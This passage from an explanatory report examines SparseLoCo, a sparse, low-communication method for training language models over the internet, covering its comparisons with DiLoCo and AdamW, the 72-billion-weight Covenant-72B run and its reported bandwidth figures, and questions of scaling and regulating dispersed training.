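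SparseLoCo compares more favourably on a mixture-of-experts model, which activates only part of its network for each token (here, 273 million of 645 million weights). It reached a loss of 2.741, against 2.803 for DiLoCo and 2.739 for AdamW. Sarfi and colleagues tuned both baselines for this model but reused SparseLoCo's earlier settings, so the tuning favoured the baselines this time. On a 512-million-weight GPT-2, an older architecture, SparseLoCo reached 2.89 and DiLoCo 2.92, both with reused settings.

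### How the messages travel

The message sizes above apply when a worker uploads each message once, to a central server or to cloud storage that the other workers read from. SparseLoCo's live runs use cloud storage. The comparison is very different in a ring, where each worker passes data only to its neighbour.

DiLoCo's messages suit a ring because they can be added together on the way. The workers cut the pseudo-gradient, of size $W$, into $R$ pieces. Each piece travels around the ring while every worker adds its own numbers to it, and then the finished sums travel around once more. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SCAPE*, a paper on sparse communication inside datacenters, give the standard formula for this procedure, called ring all-reduce. Each worker sends

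$$2W\,\frac{R-1}{R},$$

which never exceeds $2W$ however many workers join.

SparseLoCo's workers each pick different positions, so their messages do not line up for adding. The simple solution is to pass every message on unchanged until all workers have it. With messages of size $s$, each worker then sends $(R-1)\,s$, which keeps growing with the number of workers. DiLoCo's traffic divided by SparseLoCo's is

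$$\frac{2W(R-1)/R}{(R-1)\,s} = \frac{2W}{R\,s}.$$

With $W = 512$ MB and $s = 17.2$ MB, each of $R$ workers sends about $60/R$ times as much data with DiLoCo as with SparseLoCo. With eight workers, each sends 896 MB with DiLoCo and 120 MB with SparseLoCo, a ratio of about 7, compared with 30 for the message sizes alone. The ratio is less than 2 at 32 workers, and the two methods send the same amount near 60 workers. This break-even point rises to about 190 workers at 0.78 percent density and falls to about 12 at the 25 percent density that SparseLoCo needs at $H = 250$.

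Sarfi and colleagues mention a possible improvement, in which workers merge messages along the way by adding the entries that overlap. But Zheng and colleagues explain that merged messages become less sparse. If workers chose their positions independently at 3.12 percent density, eight workers would together cover 22 percent of the entries, and 32 workers would cover 64 percent. The true figures are probably lower, because real workers train the same model on similar text and should choose more of the same positions.

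Synchronizing the model in parts can lower the peak load without changing the total amount of data sent. In a test with a 1-billion-weight model, workers synchronized a third of the layers every 5 steps instead of all of them every 15. The largest message fell from 35 MB to 11.7 MB, and the loss stayed at 2.51.

### How well tuned the DiLoCo baseline is

Sarfi and colleagues tuned the methods at $H = 15$ and reused the settings at longer intervals. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (Horoi, Thérien and colleagues, 2026), a later paper with two of the same authors, suggests that this hurt DiLoCo badly. Horoi and colleagues adapted SparseLoCo's code and retuned DiLoCo at each interval, again using a model with 178 million weights, DCLM text, eight workers and the same batch size.

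| Experiment | AdamW DDP | DiLoCo | DiLoCo's gap to AdamW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarfi and colleagues, $H = 15$ | 2.91 | 2.97 | 0.06 |
| Sarfi and colleagues, $H = 100$ | 2.91 | 3.12 | 0.21 |
| Horoi and colleagues, $H = 30$ | 2.881 | 2.950 | 0.07 |
| Horoi and colleagues, $H = 120$ | 2.881 | 2.976 | 0.10 |

The AdamW losses differ by 0.03, so comparing the gaps to AdamW is safer than comparing the losses directly. Retuned DiLoCo at $H = 120$ is 0.10 behind AdamW, and SparseLoCo at $H = 100$, at its best density, is 0.12 behind. SparseLoCo's lead at long intervals could therefore be due entirely to tuning. Retuning might improve SparseLoCo too, but it already had the advantage of an extra setting, density, and its result at each long interval is the best of several densities.

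The result at $H = 15$ is more convincing. SparseLoCo matches AdamW's loss there in the 178-million-weight model, and none of the retuned DiLoCo results with eight workers come as close to AdamW.

Horoi and colleagues also tested DiLoCo without momentum. It did best with an outer learning rate of 1.6, well above 1.0, the highest rate Sarfi and colleagues tried. At 1.6, removing momentum raised the loss by 0.04, compared with 0.11 in Sarfi and colleagues' test, although the two tests also used different models and intervals.

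Another of their experiments counts against the idea that sparse averaging is itself beneficial. It tested two methods from model merging that discard part of each worker's update before averaging. Neither improved on plain averaging, and both got worse as they discarded more. However, SparseLoCo may behave differently because it has error feedback, while these methods permanently lose whatever they discard.

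The SparseLoCo paper reports no repeated runs with different random seeds. A loss advantage of 0.06 is probably too large to be luck, especially as it recurs at two model sizes, but the 0.01 advantage in the 2-billion-weight model could easily be luck. The closest thing to a repeat is in *Heterogeneous Low-Bandwidth Pre-Training of LLMs* (Obeidi, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026), which reports a loss of 3.07 without quantization for a model with 178 million weights, $H = 50$ and 0.78 percent density, compared with 3.08 in the original paper. This is reassuring about the code, but the result comes from the same team and has no DiLoCo run for comparison.

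### Comparisons by other groups

No independent group appears to have published a comparison that includes SparseLoCo. Papers on rival methods usually use DiLoCo and ordinary training as their main baselines. *AutoLoCo* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), for example, does this for a method that adjusts the interval during training.

The closest thing to an outside test is in *SPICE*, by Cagnasso, Kopyshevskiy and colleagues (2026), though Belilovsky is an author of that paper too. In the SPICE method, workers exchange sparse sets of weights with a changing selection of peers. For comparison, the team ran SparseLoCo on FineWeb, another public collection of web text, at 3.125 percent density, without quantization and synchronizing after every step.

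| Model | Workers | AdamW DDP | SparseLoCo, $H = 1$ | SPICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 134M | 8 | 3.17 | 3.27 | 3.19 |
| 134M | 32 | 3.17 | 3.32 | 3.20 |
| 134M | 128 | 3.17 | 3.42 | 3.23 |
| 551M | 8 | 2.63 | 2.71 | 2.65 |
| 551M | 32 | 2.63 | 2.78 | 2.70 |

SparseLoCo does much worse here than in its own paper, with a loss 0.08 to 0.10 higher than AdamW's even with eight workers. The setting is unusual for SparseLoCo because $H = 1$ removes the local steps, which are half of the method. AdamW also evens out update sizes, so after a single step the entries may be too similar in size for top-k to select among them usefully. Cagnasso and colleagues did not test SparseLoCo at $H = 15$, so their results do not contradict the original comparison. They show that communicating more often does not guarantee a lower loss with SparseLoCo, and that its loss keeps rising with the number of workers up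 to 128.

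## Runs over the internet and what they show

SparseLoCo cuts traffic to save training time. To measure the saving, Sarfi and colleagues, in *Communication Efficient LLM Pre-training with SparseLoCo*, timed their 512-million-weight model with eight workers and $H = 15$ on connections of about 300 megabits per second (Mb/s), a common speed for rented GPU machines. SparseLoCo reached DiLoCo's final loss about two hours sooner. Compression added only 0.03 percent to the computation in each round.

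Part of that lead comes from sending less data. In a ring, a DiLoCo worker sends 896 MB per round, which takes 24 seconds at 300 Mb/s and adds up to about 65 minutes over the run. SparseLoCo's 120 MB per round adds up to about 9 minutes, so if the test used a ring, sending less saved a little under an hour. The rest probably comes from SparseLoCo's lower loss. Its run ends at 2.70, so it passes DiLoCo's final loss of 2.76 before it finishes.

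Sarfi and colleagues simulated the timing of training a 70-billion-weight model, assuming 16 workers with eight Nvidia B200 GPUs each, running at 40 percent of their theoretical speed. At 1 gigabit per second, compute utilization (the share of time spent computing) stayed above 95 percent. They calculated this from message sizes and bandwidth, but live runs also have to cope with slow machines and participants who leave.

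### Covenant-72B

Templar's first live runs trained models of 1 to 8 billion weights. Its next run trained Covenant-72B, which has 72.7 billion weights, on about 1.1 trillion tokens. *Covenant-72B*, the March 2026 report on the run, describes an open system that anyone with a machine of at least eight B200 GPUs could join as a peer. Each round combined the work of at most 20 peers, and 16.9 on average. At least 70 different peers contributed over the run.

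Peers took $H = 30$ inner steps per round and exchanged their messages through cloud storage. Because the peers were strangers earning tokens for their work, a system called Gauntlet was used to select which updates to include. It applies a submission to the model and measures whether the loss falls on small samples of text. It penalizes a peer whose update lowers the loss more on random text than on the text assigned to that peer, which is a sign of copying. Gauntlet also rescales updates so that no single peer can dominate the average.

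On average, 24.4 peers submitted work in each round, and about 30 percent of submissions went unused. Some of these were faulty or dishonest, while others were surplus because the team kept spare peers to replace any that dropped out.

The Covenant-72B team had announced in Templar's *Checkpoint One* that the run would use at least 1.2 trillion tokens. Fewer peers took part than expected, and around inner step 80,000 the team held the inner learning rate flat for 13,500 steps to stretch the schedule. Around step 110,000 the loss began to level off, and lowering the outer learning rate from 1.0 to 0.65 helped. The value of 1.0 had worked best in the small experiments, but those lasted only 163 rounds, compared with about 6,190 for Covenant-72B.

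The extra rounds probably made the low density easier to tolerate. Peers sent 64 of every 4,096 entries (1.56 percent) in each round, which comes to about 97 sends per entry over 6,190 rounds. The small experiments at $H = 15$ and 3.12 percent density had about five sends per entry. But when a peer left, its error-feedback buffer was lost, including all the changes it had not yet sent. Training evidently still worked despite these losses, but nobody has measured their effect.

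### Where the 146-fold compression comes from

The Covenant team puts its compression at more than 146 times. Each value takes 2 bits and its plain position 12. The comparison is with a full set of 32-bit numbers:

$$\frac{4096 \times 32}{64 \times (2 + 12)} = \frac{131{,}072}{896} \approx 146 .$$

Comparing against 32-bit messages makes the saving look larger than it would be in practice, because few people would send 32-bit numbers over a slow link. DiLoCo's usual 8-bit messages would be about 37 times the size of Covenant-72B's. Neither ratio includes the saving from communicating only once every 30 steps.

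### How much time communication took

*Covenant-72B* reports that communication took an average of 70 seconds after each 20-minute round of computing, for a utilization of 94.5 percent. The team compares this with its earlier 8-billion-weight run and with INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-weight model that the company Prime Intellect trained over the internet with 8-bit DiLoCo.

| | INTELLECT-1 | 8B SparseLoCo run | Covenant-72B |
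|---|---|---|---|
| GPUs per peer | 8 × H100 | 8 × H200 | 8 × B200 |
| Peers | up to 14 | 15 | up to 20 |
| Inner steps per round ($H$) | 100 | 30 | 30 |
| Computing per round | 38 min | 4.5 min | 20 min |
| Communication per round | 8.3 min | 12 s | 70 s |
| Utilization | 82.1% | 95.7% | 94.5% |

The three runs differ in model size, interval and hardware, all of which affect utilization. For example, a faster GPU lowers utilization because it shortens each round while communication takes the same amount of time.

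The 94.5 percent utilization also depends on the team's fixed 20-minute window, which counts as computing time whether or not the GPUs are busy throughout. In each window a peer processed 30 batches of 192 sequences, or about 11.8 million tokens. At the standard estimate of six operations per weight per token, each GPU averaged about $5.4 \times 10^{14}$ operations per second. The simulation of the 70-billion-weight model assumed $1.8 \times 10^{15}$, more than three times that rate. At the assumed rate, the computing would take six minutes, and 70 seconds of communication would lower utilization to about 84 percent.

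### The 70 seconds do not match the stated speeds

According to the Covenant team, a peer needed no more than 110 Mb/s for uploads and 500 Mb/s for downloads. The size of the messages makes this hard to believe. One message contains

$$72.7 \text{ billion} \times \frac{64}{4096} \times 14 \text{ bits} \approx 15.9 \text{ billion bits},$$

or about 2 GB. Uploading it at 110 Mb/s takes about 145 seconds, already twice the reported total. With 20 contributors, each peer must also download 19 messages, and at 500 Mb/s that takes about 10 minutes. In 70 seconds, a 500 Mb/s line can carry only about two messages.

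Coding the positions more tightly would not close the gap, because the upload would take 97 seconds even at the theoretical minimum of 7.36 bits per position. A peer that finished its 30 steps early could upload before the 20-minute window closed, but it would still have to download the other peers' updates.

A mix-up between megabits and megabytes is a more plausible explanation. If the speeds are in megabytes per second, the upload takes 18 seconds and the downloads take 76, which is close to 70 seconds if the two overlap or a few peers are missing. Similarly, at the same density, the 8-billion-weight run's downloads would take about 49 seconds if the speeds are in megabits per second and 6 if they are in megabytes, and the reported total is 12. But neither paper confirms the mix-up, and 500 megabytes per second is 4 gigabits per second, a datacenter connection.

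INTELLECT-1's time is easier to reproduce. With 14 nodes in a ring, each would send about 18.6 GB, which takes 8.3 minutes at about 300 Mb/s. A Covenant-72B peer receives 38 GB, twice as much, in a seventh of the time. Covenant-72B's model is also seven times larger, but if both reported times are right, much of its advantage in time must come from faster connections.

If the stated speeds are right and the time is wrong, each round needs at least 10 minutes of communication, and utilization falls to about two thirds. This unexplained discrepancy leaves open whether ordinary internet connections can support a run like this at 94.5 percent utilization, but it does not affect the quality of the finished model.

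### How good the model is

The Covenant team tested its model alongside two others trained over the internet and three trained in datacenters. Two of the datacenter models, LLM360's K2 and Meta's LLaMA-2-70B, are close to it in size. The third, LLaMA-2-7B, is ten times smaller and is not in the table. MMLU has four-choice exam questions in many subjects, so guessing scores about 25 percent. WinoGrande tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to.

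| Model | Trained over | Tokens | ARC-Challenge | HellaSwag | WinoGrande | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (10B) | internet, DiLoCo | 1T | 44.8 | 70.3 | 63.3 | 32.7 |
| Consilience (40B) | internet, DeMo | 1.2T | 31.1 | 63.7 | 57.0 | 24.2 |
| Covenant-72B | internet, SparseLoCo | 1.1T | 56.8 | 80.6 | 75.9 | 67.1 |
| K2 (65B) | datacenter | 1.4T | 53.8 | 82.9 | 76.4 | 65.5 |
| LLaMA-2-70B | datacenter | 2T | 57.4 | 84.3 | 80.4 | 65.6 |

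Covenant-72B scores slightly higher than K2 and LLaMA-2-70B on MMLU and lower than both on HellaSwag and WinoGrande. It scores far higher than the other internet-trained models, but it is also larger and was trained on different data.

These scores can't isolate the effect of SparseLoCo. LLaMA-2 dates from 2023, and Covenant-72B trained mostly on the newer DCLM text, so better data may have made up for a worse optimizer, or a better optimizer for worse data. To separate the two, someone would have to train the same model on the same data in a datacenter, with roughly as much compute as the original run. The Covenant team mentions small experiments in which its method also beat AdamW on MMLU and ARC with the same data, but gives no figures.

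The data used in the last stage of training can matter a lot. For the final 14.2 billion tokens, about 1.3 percent of the total, the team switched Covenant-72B to a higher-quality mix that included instructions, code and mathematics. This stage, called annealing, raised the model's MMLU score from 62.5 to 67.1. The 4.6-point gain is about three times its final lead over K2 or LLaMA-2-70B, both of which it trailed before annealing.

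Annealing also helps explain why the July 2026 version of the SparseLoCo paper lists a lower MMLU score for the 72-billion-weight model than the Covenant report published four months earlier (61.09 versus 67.1). Sarfi and colleagues appear to have tested a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) from before annealing. Their paper says the model was trained on 1 trillion tokens, and the model scored 62.5 just before annealing, at 1.09 trillion. Differences in testing may account for some of the gap, since K2 scores 63.9 in their table and 65.5 in the Covenant report.

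So 61 to 62.5 is the fairer estimate of what SparseLoCo achieved on web text alone, since the higher score reflects the whole training recipe. The chat version's scores need the same caution, because the team fine-tuned it on another 14.8 billion tokens without using the distributed network. It beats the chat versions of K2 and LLaMA-2-70B on following instructions and competition mathematics, but scores well below K2's chat version on grade-school word problems (63.9 against 79.0).

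The run shows that SparseLoCo can train a useful model about 37 times larger than any in the controlled comparisons, for thousands of rounds, while peers join and leave. Nobody knows whether SparseLoCo still reaches a lower loss than DiLoCo at this scale, because there was no DiLoCo run of the same size.

### Machines too small for the whole model

Reducing communication does little to help someone who owns a single gaming GPU, because every Covenant-72B peer had to hold the entire model, AdamW's two running averages and the error-feedback buffer. At 32 bits per number, each of these four takes about 290 GB. The team saved GPU memory by moving the buffer out while the peer computed and moving the AdamW averages out while it compressed its update, but each peer still needed eight of Nvidia's most powerful chips.

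Obeidi and colleagues tested a way around this in January 2026. Several weaker machines share one copy of the model, each holding a quarter of the layers, and pass intermediate results from one to the next. Exchanging these results at every step would normally overwhelm a slow link, so the method compresses them by 87.5 percent, projecting them onto a smaller set of directions chosen at random before training. Well-connected machines skip this compression, and SparseLoCo synchronizes all the copies.

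| Model | No extra compression | Half the copies compressed | All copies compressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 178M | 3.07 | 3.12 | 3.14 |
| 512M | 2.73 | 2.82 | 2.84 |
| 1B | 2.747 | not tested | 2.910 |

At 512 million weights, the increase in loss of 0.09 to 0.11 is larger than SparseLoCo's whole advantage over DiLoCo in the main comparison, and at 1 billion weights it grows to 0.16, though Obeidi and colleagues call the increase modest. Retuning reduced the increase by about 0.02 at 512 million weights. Training the half-compressed version on 20 percent more text lowered its loss to 2.75, so slower machines could partly make up the difference by training longer. The bandwidth results come from simulation, and the method has not yet been tested over real internet links.

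Macrocosmos, another developer on Bittensor, has also split one model across machines around the world. It started in June 2025 with the goal of a 15-billion-weight model in five stages, and later announced a run with a model of roughly 100 billion weights in *Orion-100B*.

### How far this is from the frontier

Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark called Covenant-72B impressive but "a long way from the frontier" in issue 449 of his newsletter, *ImportAI*. He wrote that the run used about 160 chips, while modern frontier models are trained on tens to hundreds of thousands. He compared Covenant-72B's performance with that of LLaMA-2, which was then almost three years old. He could still imagine distributed training producing many of the models that run on people's own devices, while the largest models stay in the cloud.

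In *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), written while Covenant-72B was still training, the research group Epoch AI is more optimistic about the technology than about the supply of chips. It argues that bandwidth won't be the limit any time soon. It estimates that 4-bit messages with 25 percent density would allow a model eight times larger than INTELLECT-1, and Covenant-72B compresses far more than that.

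The harder problem is gathering enough computing power. The largest internet runs used about 1,000 times less computation than the largest frontier models of the time. Computation for internet runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with 5-fold for frontier training, and at those rates would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI looked at two earlier networks to judge whether such growth could last. Folding@home, which used volunteers' computers to simulate proteins, could have supported a training run of about $2 \times 10^{25}$ operations in 100 days at its peak. Hardware worth as much as Bitcoin's, about \$30 billion, could support one of $3 \times 10^{27}$. Epoch AI sees room, based on these comparisons, for internet training networks to grow 30 to 3,000 times, but does not expect them to reach the frontier this decade.

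Epoch AI may have started from too high an estimate of the speed of Templar's network. It used $9 \times 10^{17}$ operations per second, 300 times below a frontier datacenter. Covenant-72B's batch size and round length imply only about $8 \times 10^{16}$ with all 20 peers working, which would make the gap nearly 4,000-fold. Epoch AI's figure is closer to the theoretical maximum for 160 B200s.

Adding peers also makes training less efficient and increases traffic. Epoch AI extrapolates from published DiLoCo results that a run with 10,000 nodes would need about six times the computation of a centralized run to reach the same quality. SparseLoCo's loss also rises with the number of workers, but its traffic becomes a problem sooner. With messages the size of Covenant-72B's, each of 1,000 peers would have to download about 2 TB per round, which takes almost nine hours at 500 Mb/s. A server could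 merge the messages first, but merged messages are less sparse. Using a few dozen much larger peers, each a datacenter, is probably a more practical way to grow.

### Detecting and regulating dispersed training

Governments can find a large datacenter by its size and power use, and many proposals for regulating AI depend on this. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) examines what happens when training no longer needs a large datacenter. It distinguishes distributed training, in which one organization coordinates several sites, from decentralized training, in which a community contributes the machines and nobody is in charge.

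Both make it easier to hide a large run. Some rules apply only above a threshold of total computation, and a developer could avoid attention by renting smaller amounts from several cloud companies and training across them. Investigators might notice the traffic between the sites, but low-communication methods produce less of it. INTELLECT-1's nodes synchronized only once every 38 minutes, and a developer trying to hide a run could vary the timing. Kryś and colleagues suggest that cloud companies verify their customers and share information, but consider progress on this too slow.

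A second difficulty is that a decentralized run without a coordinator has no obvious off switch, since the other machines can continue if one stops. Kryś and colleagues also see benefits, including less concentration of power and the chance to train on private data without collecting it in one place. They expect export controls on chips to remain useful, because these methods reduce communication but not computation. The largest companies can also adopt these methods, and they have more chips.

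Covenant-72B only partly fits this picture. Anyone with the hardware could join, but the peers relied on a validator to choose the contributions and on one company, Cloudflare, to store them. An authority that wanted to stop the run could have gone to either. The run also used only about $5 \times 10^{23}$ operations, a twentieth of the $10^{25}$ above which the EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk.

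On 9 April 2026, Covenant AI announced that it was leaving the Bittensor network. Its founder, Sam Dare, accused Bittensor co-founder Jacob Steeves of secretly keeping control of the network and cutting off the company's token rewards, according to The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026). Steeves replied that he had no power to suspend the rewards and had sold only a small share of his tokens, The Block reported in *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026).

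Steeves then replaced Templar's system with a competition called Teutonic. According to TAO Daily's *Teutonic is live*, challengers try to beat the current best model's loss, and the winner collects all the rewards. The competition has produced a 10-billion-weight model, and Steeves has said he wants to reach 1 trillion. A 110-billion-weight successor has only random starting weights, and greyAll's *Teutonic-II 110B Genesis* describes it as not yet pretrained. Teutonic doesn't need SparseLoCo because challengers enter finished models instead of averaging their updates every round. Covenant-72B remains the largest known run to use the method.
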